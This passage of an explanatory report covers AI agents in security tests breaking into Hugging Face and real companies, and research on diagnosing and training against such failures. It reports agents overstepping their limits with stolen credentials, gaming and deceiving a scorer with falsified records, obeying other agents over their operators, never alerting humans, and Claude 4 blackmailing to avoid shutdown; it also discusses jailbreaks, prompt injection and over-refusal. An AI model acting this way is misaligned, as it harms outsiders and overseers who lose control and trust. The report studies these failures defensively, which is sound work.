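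METR found the agents' instructions clear. Each agent was told to use one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. But for many of the tasks, the specified vulnerability could not lead to the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the targets. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

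An agent given an impossible task cannot both retrieve the flag and keep to the permitted method. It should stop and report that the task seems to be broken, but these agents looked for a way to get a passing score instead.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found they could leave messages in a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the vulnerability. They did not submit these flags because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way.

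OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. As METR understands it, the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they had. Instead, they spent days planning deception to get past a check that did not exist, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

METR sorted the reasons 100 agents gave in their chains of thought when they joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could give more than one reason.

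| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis classified about 60% of agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI emphasises the second motive and describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because METR found the motives hard to separate and had no time to check the classifications in detail. But the difference matters for the diagnosis, because an agent that looks up answers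 is taking a shortcut through its task, while one that studies the scorer after concluding that its task is impossible is pursuing the score instead.

### What the agents knew

The transcripts that METR read show that agents often recognised the attack as out of scope. A few weeks earlier, on 29 July, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. It quoted a Hugging Face employee's impression that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may have been right about the lack of malice.

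One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

Ethical objections sometimes changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). METR thinks the agent that vetoed the email probably took part in the break-in too.

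The agents also gave each other a surprising amount of authority. Messages from the board reached an agent as tool output, and OpenAI had given them no authority. Yet one coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks because the others wanted the results, and one of them reasoned, "We should obey collective."

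Role confusion does not explain this well, because the agents knew they were reading messages from other agents. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this habit carried over to improvised channels. METR did not investigate whether that is correct.

METR searched roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. Some saw no way to contact anyone and did not look for one. Another reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, although the limits of the task had stopped very few agents from joining the break-in.

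The individual quotations are stronger evidence than the percentages. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and more text than people could read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for most of the reading. The researchers warn that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information. About 7% of the transcripts contain tool results that agents had falsified, though METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique.

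### A repair that lasted a day

OpenAI had already tried fixing only the software. According to its technical report, the improvised messages began in May, when an agent could not find a file it needed and left a note asking others to upload it. By 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to the shared service, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI took the compromised system offline, blocked the weakness it had found and restricted the requests agents could make to the service. It restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to exchange messages and used a different, previously unknown weakness to reach the internet.

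Closing one route did not stop the agents from looking for the next. This is not a clean experiment, because the repair left other weaknesses open, and a properly sealed environment would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents tried. The research model had also been in training while the first message board was available, and replacing the service could not remove what the model had learned there.

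OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs behind this model, and that training had sometimes rewarded these attempts. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a positive reward. The missing function was an ordinary implementation bug, but the reward taught the model to work around restrictions, and adding the function later would not have undone that.

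The limit in ExploitGym may also have been easy to misread. METR's description suggests that the instructions presented it partly as a rule about scoring, and the agents treated it as a scoring problem. OpenAI later repeated the test with the software and system prompt from its Codex coding product, which tell the model to stay within bounds. Attempts to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of the earlier rate. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI's own tests, and the two set-ups differed in more than that instruction. Still, the results suggest that the behaviour depends heavily on how developers state the limits.

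People also made mistakes that were not coding errors or failures of the model's reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and decided that the run could continue. The leaders of incident response did not learn until later how significant the message board was.

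OpenAI also revised its public account as it learned more. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records several of these changes, including a later statement that there had been limited use of four accounts on outside services.

### Real companies in a fictional exercise

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin checking its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, had identified three incidents by the next day and published its findings on 30 July. Of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, six had reached the systems of real organisations, and four of those six involved the same organisation (quoted in Willison, 2026).

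The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. As PBS reports, the models received a fictional scenario and learned that a secret was hidden on another machine. The exercise was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but someone had misconfigured the third-party environment, so models looking for imaginary companies could reach real ones. The models ran without the usual filters and monitoring, though they still had their safety training.

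The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, the model continued after recognising that the system was real. An internal research model stopped once it reached the same conclusion.

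Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in the hour it was available. According to Anthropic's reply to Congress, quoted in a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the model had correctly worked out that publishing the package would be an attack on real systems if its environment was real. It then "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

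The people who ran the exercise could authorise an attack on their own test machines, but not on a stranger's. Their permission depended on the targets being fictional, so it lapsed when the targets turned out to be real. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its targets as real but continued without permission, much as the agents at Hugging Face did. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that its targets were fictional, although it had identified what was at stake.

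Its guess was not a foolish one in general. Only about one run in 23,500 reached a real organisation, so a model that always assumes it is in a simulation will nearly always be right. But the cost of being wrong matters as well. Let *p* be the probability that the target is real, *g* the value of finishing the exercise and *L* the harm of attacking a real organisation. Going ahead makes sense only if

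(1 − *p*)*g* > *pL*, or equivalently *p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If the harm is 1,000 times the value of a finished test, the model has to be more than 99.9% sure that the target is fictional. A low average rate does not justify that much confidence once the model has seen specific signs that this target is real.

Mythos 5's reasoning resembles the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach described, where a model recognises that a request is harmful and then assumes something that would make it acceptable. In both cases, it is unclear whether the assumption led to the decision or only justified it afterwards, and Anthropic's published description does not settle this for Mythos 5.

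Repairing the configuration would have helped more here than the repair did at OpenAI. If the environment had been properly closed, the models would have attacked only test machines, as intended, and Mythos 5's belief would have been true. Opus 4.7 would still have been willing to continue against a target it knew to be real, but the test would probably not have revealed this.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this incident from the other three. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, not through a misconfiguration, so a correct configuration would not have prevented these actions. As in the other incidents, the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

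In a later published assessment of how the models had behaved, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". At the end of August it was still planning an independent review by METR, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The public account of what the models believed therefore rests on Anthropic's own reading of its transcripts.

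### Alignment or containment?

Commentators disagree about whether these incidents are mainly failures of alignment or equally failures of containment and testing. Alignment means that a model's aims and conduct match what its developers and users want, and containment means keeping the model inside the environment they have set for it.

On the alignment view, a model that spends an hour looking for a way to publish against instructions has failed whether or not it finds one, and a stronger sandbox changes only whether it succeeds. People who hold this view also reject OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", by which it meant impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Any large collection of tasks will contain some broken ones, developers train models to be persistent, and agents increasingly work in groups.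 The three factors are also connected, since the agents that went looking for help were the ones with impossible tasks. Faulty conditions will therefore be common, and models have to behave acceptably in them.

One argument for containment and testing is that developers could have foreseen these failures. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with the filters off, so it had good reason to expect them to try to break out of the test environment. The conflict over Slack and GitHub was also predictable. Similarly, an agent told to fill in a grant application without sending it will find a form whose last instruction is to press "submit". Developers can write many such cases in advance and measure how often a model gets them wrong, without a theory of the model's ultimate goals. OpenAI already had rules for this kind of conflict in its Model Spec, but its tests before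 deployment did not catch the model breaking them.

OpenAI accepts part of both arguments. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and its technical report draws separate lessons for security and alignment.

The argument for containment is stronger when the goal is to protect outsiders. Containment would have kept the agents out of Hugging Face and the three organisations that Claude models entered, and nobody yet knows how to train a model reliably enough to make it unnecessary. But advocates of alignment have the better argument about how long that protection lasts. OpenAI's fix in early July held for about a day against agents that were still looking for a way out, and in the UK incident the model had been deliberately given internet access.

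Misjudged scope would also be much harder to detect in a model that chose its actions to look good in tests. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to falsify their records, but in the cases METR saw, they did so to fool the automated scorer and seldom reasoned about hiding anything from people. They also seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their chains of thought, where they wrote down their plans in detail.

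## How do researchers find where the reasoning went wrong?

METR's investigators learned why agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face mostly by reading what the agents wrote to themselves. A chain of thought is the easiest evidence to collect after a failure, but it can omit things that influenced the model, so researchers also examine the model's activations, its training data and the rewards it received during training.

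### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought can show at which step an argument went wrong. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort faulty reasoning into nine types. A model can misread the question, miss a condition or translate a term into the wrong symbol. It can commit a logical fallacy, miscalculate or contradict itself. It can also get stuck in a loop, drift from its goal or jump to a conclusion. The researchers found all nine types among 4,155 chains of thought, some from ordinary problems and some from attacks. They then gave the list to a second language model and had it check each step as it appeared. On a test set of 450 chains, the best version of this checker located the faulty step 87% of the time.

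These types describe flawed reasoning, but Wang and colleagues point out that logically sound reasoning can also produce harmful content. If OpenAI's speedrun model forgot the instruction to post only to Slack, it missed a condition. But if it remembered the instruction and decided that finishing the task mattered more, its reasoning might not fit any of the nine types.

Finding a faulty step also helps only if the written steps are the ones that led to the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how often they are in 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 on general academic subjects and 198 on graduate-level science. It then answered each question six more times, each time with a different hint towards the same wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs across all models. Five of the hints were in words, and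 the sixth moved the wrong answer to position A.

Young counted an answer as influenced if the model switched to the hinted answer. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, then classified whether the chain of thought openly depended on the hint. The five verbal hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the judge found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters explained little of the difference.

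| Hint towards the wrong answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

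The second method gave 82.6% overall. It accepted any chain that contained a telling phrase, such as "the professor believes", and passed only the rest to the judges. Sonnet had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor, which probably explains the 43-point gap in that row. A model can mention the professor and then give an argument about chemistry without stating which one determined its answer.

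An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, using the same six kinds of hint, put DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate at 39%, whereas Young found 74.8%. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed. In some cases, the model may also have been right not to mention the hint. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and Larsen's experiments showed that a model's response can change between runs even at temperature zero. Young's method would therefore count an answer as influenced by the hint even if it switched to the hinted option by chance.

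Whatever the exact rate, people who see only the final answer learn much less than people who can also read the chain of thought. In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought and 28.6% of their answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%.

What an agent mentions in its chain of thought is better evidence than what it leaves out. An agent that writes that its user authorised only the target server clearly had that information available, but if an agent never mentions the limits of its task, an investigator can't tell whether it overlooked them. Even a mention doesn't show that the thought changed the outcome, so Ri and colleagues sampled answers before and after each apparent change of mind.

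Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete, because it only has to correlate with the behaviour that matters. The agents at Hugging Face wrote down their plans at length, which supports this view. But Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. An investigator looking for a habit that training has rewarded may therefore find no trace of it in the chain of thought.

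### Projecting an activation onto a direction

Activations can contain information that the model doesn't write down. Researchers usually read it by projecting an activation onto a direction. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a model's average activation is (4, 1, 2) when it refuses and (1, 1, −2) when it complies. The difference, (3, 0, 4), points from compliance towards refusal. Its length is √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1:

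*v* = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Researchers project a new activation *h* onto *v* by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For *h* = (2, 7, 1), the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. For *h* = (−1, 7, −1), it is −1.4, so the first activation lies further towards refusal. The 7 has no effect because refusals and compliant answers don't differ in that position.

A probe turns the projection into a score between 0 and 1 by adding a constant *b* and applying the function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). If *b* is −1.5, a projection halfway between the two averages scores 0.5, and the two activations score 0.62 and 0.05. The role probes of Ye and colleagues apply the same principle to more than two categories.

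As with those probes, the score depends on the training examples. If all the refusals here had been short, *v* might also measure length.

### A drop just before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, used a probe to track refusal token by token through a model's reasoning. They trained it on the last-layer activations at the last token of 256 examples. Some examples were refusals of harmful requests, and the rest were ordinary answers from a collection of everyday chats. The probe classified more than 95% of the validation examples correctly.

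In models that often comply with harmful requests, the refusal score rose as they reasoned about one, then levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where fixed text closes the reasoning and the answer begins. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff, and it was larger in the deeper layers. Models with better safety records, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose at the end. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made a vulnerable model answer immediately, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

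Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that the model abandons at the last moment. But in the probe's training data, all the refusals answered harmful requests and all the other responses answered harmless ones, so the probe may partly measure whether the model recognises harm. Yong and Bach found that recognising harm is largely separate from the model's willingness to comply.

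In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured harmfulness and refusal separately in Qwen3-4B. They derived the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests the model refused with harmful requests it answered. During the model's reasoning, harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart, but the refusal scores of refused and answered requests overlapped. This favours the more cautious reading of the cliff, although Ri and colleagues could predict refusal fairly well from the first token of reasoning in four other models. The drop still needs an explanation on either reading, because the request is just as harmful at the end of the reasoning as in the middle.

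### The attention heads responsible

The text that closes the reasoning is always the same, so the cause of the drop must come from earlier tokens. Attention heads carry information between tokens. Each head gives different weights to the earlier tokens, combines information from them into a vector and adds this vector to the current token's activation. Because these vectors are added together, researchers can measure each head's contribution separately. In the example above, a head that adds (−3, 2, −2) to the activation (2, 7, 1) contributes −3.4 along *v*, and the projection falls from 2.0 to −1.4.

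Yin and colleagues tested each head at the point of the drop by setting the output of the other heads in its layer to zero and applying the probe to what remained. A few heads, scattered through the deeper layers, pushed strongly away from refusal. The researchers call these refusal suppression heads.

This measurement shows what a head adds, but not whether the model's answer depends on it. To test that, the researchers switched off the most suppressive heads by multiplying their output by zero, then let the model continue. Switching off 3% of heads brought attack success below 10%, and the refusal score more than doubled when 10% were off. The paper is inconsistent about whether these are percentages of all heads or only of the suppression heads. The researchers didn't generate answers with 10% off because the text can become incoherent.

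The intervention is good evidence that these heads contribute to compliance, but it is a poor way to repair a model. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that one activation can serve several tasks at once, that models partly compensate for missing components, and that standard software for running models doesn't support such changes. Switching off heads that suppress refusal could also make a model refuse harmless requests, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

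The heads that Yan and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B have the opposite role. When a user switches off the model's thinking, the input still contains an empty space where the reasoning would go. These heads attend to that space as the model begins to answer a harmful request, which supports refusal. With thinking switched on, the head that the researchers trace as an example attends instead to the word that introduces the assistant's turn. Removing these heads lowered the refusal score more than removing randomly chosen ones. The comparison is needed because damaging any part of a model can change its behaviour.

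The two findings are compatible. One study found heads that support refusal, mostly in the lower layers of a model with its thinking turned off, and the other found heads that suppress refusal in the deeper layers of models that had just finished thinking. Neither study found a part of the model that handles only refusal. Yan and colleagues also set individual neurons linked to refusal to zero. Harmful answers rose by an average of 13.3 percentage points, whereas they fell by 2.2 when random neurons were set to zero. But accuracy in mathematics fell by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for random neurons, so the neurons that supported refusal also contributed to mathematics.

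### Choosing training examples by the size of the drop

Yin and colleagues then used the cliff to choose examples for safety training. For each example, they subtracted the refusal score at the end of the reasoning, *I*′, from the score on the plateau, *I*:

misalignment score = *I* − *I*′

If a model falls from 0.9 to 0.2 on an example, that example's score is 0.7. The researchers took the 700 highest-scoring examples from a set of about 40,000 safety examples and trained two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on them, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing examples.

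| Test and model size | No safety training | All examples (about 40,000) | Chosen by keywords (21,566) | Chosen by a judge model (5,616) | Largest drop in refusal (700) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on JailbreakBench, 8 billion | 32.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Attack success on JailbreakBench, 7 billion | 31.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Attack success on WildJailbreak, 8 billion | 19.0% | 2.0% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
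| Attack success on WildJailbreak, 7 billion | 38.0% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, 8 billion | 42.7% | 40.7% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, 7 billion | 45.4% | 42.9% | 43.4% | 43.7% | 44.7% |
| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, 8 billion | 40.7% | 41.3% | 40.9% | 40.5% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, 7 billion | 41.8% | 39.9% | 40.8% | 40.4% | 41.2% |

Training on the 700 examples achieved most, but not all, of the reduction in attack success that came from training on the full set, and it reduced the models' reasoning ability slightly less. (The 700 examples are about 1.7% of the data according to the abstract, but 1.3% according to the introduction.)

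The comparison has no column for 700 randomly chosen examples. Yong and Bach's repair needed only fifty safety examples, which they hadn't selected by any internal measure, so a small set may work well however developers choose it. The comparison's result fits the idea that vulnerable models already recognise harm and need little new training to act on it, but it doesn't show that the size of the drop makes an example useful.

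### Retraining without the suspect data

Researchers can use activations to locate where in a model refusal is lost, but not to identify what in its training caused the problem. The most direct way to find the cause is to retrain the model with some of the data changed. Yan and colleagues did a simple version of this after finding that fine-tuning on mathematics made models comply with more harmful requests. They kept the same problem texts but replaced the task with one that required only copying. The rate of harmful answers fell by 0.05 percentage points with the copying task, whereas it rose by 5.27 points with the reasoning task. Exposure to the problem texts was therefore not the cause of the increase.

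Retraining is too expensive to apply to one example at a time, since a dataset of 400,000 examples would need 400,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If *z* is a training example and φ a measure of the behaviour, the estimated effect of giving *z* slightly more weight is

influence(*z*) = −∇φ · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

∇*L*(*z*) describes how the model's error on *z* changes as its weights change, and ∇φ describes how the behaviour changes. The sign is negative because training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. *H* measures how the slope of the total error changes as the weights move, and its inverse corrects for some weight changes being easier to make than others. The result is again a kind of projection, so an example has a large influence if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that affects the behaviour.

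Researchers commonly define φ by a single answer, and the method then tends to return training examples that share the answer's vocabulary. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that responded to a question about revenge with violent advice, mixed with remarks about identity checks and privacy. Standard influence functions traced the response to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the researchers instead defined φ as the projection of the model's activation onto a direction for "evil", the method found data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

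They tested the rankings by retraining models on subsets of four datasets, each of which mixed good examples with bad ones, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the models' "evil" scores, as rated by a judge, and their method did this better than standard influence functions. Most of the damage came from a small part of the data. Training on the full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only its most influential examples produced a score roughly ten times as high.

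Kowal and colleagues also tried projecting each training example onto the direction, which took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of nearly 20 minutes. This worked well when the bad data resembled the bad behaviour, but sometimes failed completely when the two were very different, as when training on faulty arithmetic made a model malicious. An investigator who doesn't yet know the cause can't tell which case applies.

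### A safety failure in OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a safety failure that nobody had deliberately introduced. It appeared in OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and intermediate versions. One training stage, direct preference optimisation, used 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one accepted and one rejected. After that stage, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. It complied in about 7.6% of responses to 120 such requests, but had almost never done so before that stage.

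The researchers found this without looking for it. For a sample of real user prompts, they computed the difference in activations between the model's answers before and after this stage of training. They did the same for the rejected and accepted answers in a sample of training pairs. They then grouped prompts and pairs whose differences pointed the same way. One group contained harmful prompts with detailed instructions, along with training pairs in which the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

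To test the connection, the researchers ranked all the pairs by how closely the pairs matched the behaviour. They then either removed the top 30,000 or switched their labels so that the model learned to prefer the rejected answer, and repeated this stage of training.

| How the 30,000 pairs were chosen | Harmful answers after removing them | Harmful answers after switching their labels |
|---|---|---|
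| At random | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| By a gradient-based estimate of influence | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| By a judge model's toxicity scores | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| By matching activations | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The removal results are the clearest. Removing the matching pairs cut harmful answers by more than half, while removing 30,000 random pairs made little difference. Switching labels worked even better, but switching random labels also helped, so part of that improvement didn't come from finding the right pairs. Switching also lowered the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 72.5% to about 68%, whereas removal left that score unchanged.

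When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, the judge model and the gradient method both did better than the ranking by activations. Random removals gave results from 6.7% to 8.2%, which suggests that differences of about a percentage point may be noise from retraining.

Xiao and Aranguri traced the failure back one step further. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, GPT-4o had scored them against a rubric, and the top-scoring answer had become the accepted one. Some of the twenty models had supplied far more than their share of the harmful accepted answers. The researchers ranked the pairs by their best match with any single example of the behaviour and removed everything from the four most over-represented models, which reduced the rate to 1.2%. The failure therefore seems to have started with GPT-4o sometimes scoring a compliant answer above a refusal.

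The study covers one behaviour in one family of models. It reports that no other recent and competitive open model comes with the data and intermediate versions needed for such a test. Only the developers of closed models can run the test on those models.

An attribution score can suggest which training examples caused a behavior, but it can't confirm this without retraining. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a gradient-based search of OLMo-3-7B's training data that repeatedly returned an example in which a user asks for a discriminatory speech set in an imagined future. The answer discusses the safety problem and adds a disclaimer, then provides the speech. A search by text similarity had missed this example. It closely resembles self-jailbreaking, which Yong and Bach could not trace to the examples that taught s1.1 to reason. A model might learn self-jailbreaking from examples like this one at another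 stage of training, but testing that would require removing them and training again.

### Tracing a habit to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a habit may come from the scoring rather than from any text that people collected. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced one such habit after its GPT-5 models started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was harmless, but the investigation would have followed much the same steps for a dangerous one.

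In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include the word "goblin" in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not consider this alarming at the time.

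The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where it occurred. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next.

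OpenAI then compared how each reward had scored answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

This did not explain the goblins in conversations where nobody had chosen that personality. So the researchers tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit had spread beyond it. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and earlier models had presumably written some of those examples. When a model mentions goblins more often, more of the training examples it writes contain them, which can strengthen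 the habit in later models.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and still had the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to its Codex coding product telling the model to avoid mentioning creatures.

The case is persuasive, but it lacks the last step of the OLMo 2 study. OpenAI does not report comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained with the reward, and it says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell when the personality disappeared, but they would have fallen even if the model's weights still made them more likely, because the prompt that encouraged them was also gone.

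Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to count, although a search for related words turned up mentions of frogs that were mostly legitimate. Applying the method to an agent that exceeds its permissions is harder, because developers have to recognise that behaviour in thousands of long transcripts before they can check which rewards favoured it. OpenAI did discover that training had sometimes rewarded probing off-limits systems, but only after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

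## What can training do about these failures?

OpenAI had found the reward behind the goblins, so it could withdraw it. In other cases, no reward or example taught the bad behaviour, which came instead from a gap in the training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reached this conclusion about Claude 4, an Anthropic model family that sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where someone was about to shut it down. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, with no examples of an agent using tools. In the unfamiliar setting, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned from the internet about how AIs behave in stories. In one of the tests, it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

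Developers can fill such gaps with new examples, rewards or documents. Sometimes a few examples are enough, as with the fifty that restored refusals in Yong and Bach's model. But all these methods have drawbacks that the attack success rate doesn't measure.

### Rewarding the right ranking

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024 and trained a model to follow it. Their version had three levels: system messages, then users, then tools. OpenAI later added developers between the first two. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a newer form of the training and define the correct behaviour exactly. Each role's instructions allow some set of responses, *C*. Starting from the set of all possible responses, *B*₀, the model works down the hierarchy:

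*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if at least one response is in both sets, and *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the system message bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for a definition of it. Some responses satisfy both, such as "the smallest unit of a digital image", so the model should give one of those, and a refusal would be a mistake. If the user asks the model to repeat the word, no response satisfies both, and the model should ignore the user. (In the paper's sample conversation, the model writes about "picture elements" for several paragraphs, then slips and mentions "pixels per inch".)

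Each training task has a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message and a short program that checks the response. Tasks include keeping a PIN secret and mentioning kiwis in every answer. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that a low score would reflect a failure to rank the instructions correctly rather than a lack of skill. They graded with programs because a model can learn to fool another model that judges it.

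An attacker model, which has no safety guardrails, fills the slot. It tries a message on the current version of the model in training, sees whether the response passes the check, then revises the message and repeats until it runs out of attempts. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that pass more likely. The messages get harder as training goes on because the attacker always tests its messages on the latest version.

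The easiest way for a model to keep a PIN secret is to refuse every question about PINs. Some training tasks discourage this by including a harmless request that looks forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model's average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, so a developer who looked only at robustness would have chosen this version. But its score on tests for needless refusal fell from 95% to 83%, and its helpfulness in sensitive conversations fell from 77% to 61%.

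| GPT-5-Mini | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the higher-ranking instruction (average of 16 benchmarks) | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Resists prompt injections in OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Resists attacks in CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Human attackers' success rate per task | 36.2% | 11.7% |
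| Preferred to OpenAI's older o1 model in ordinary chats | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score for style | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The hardest test here used human attackers. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people who could refine their attacks, and usually offered a bounty of $510 for the successful ones to share. The attackers made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 compared with 33) but succeeded less often. However, when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, its success rate rose steadily. The training also made the model slightly less pleasant to talk to, as the last two rows show.

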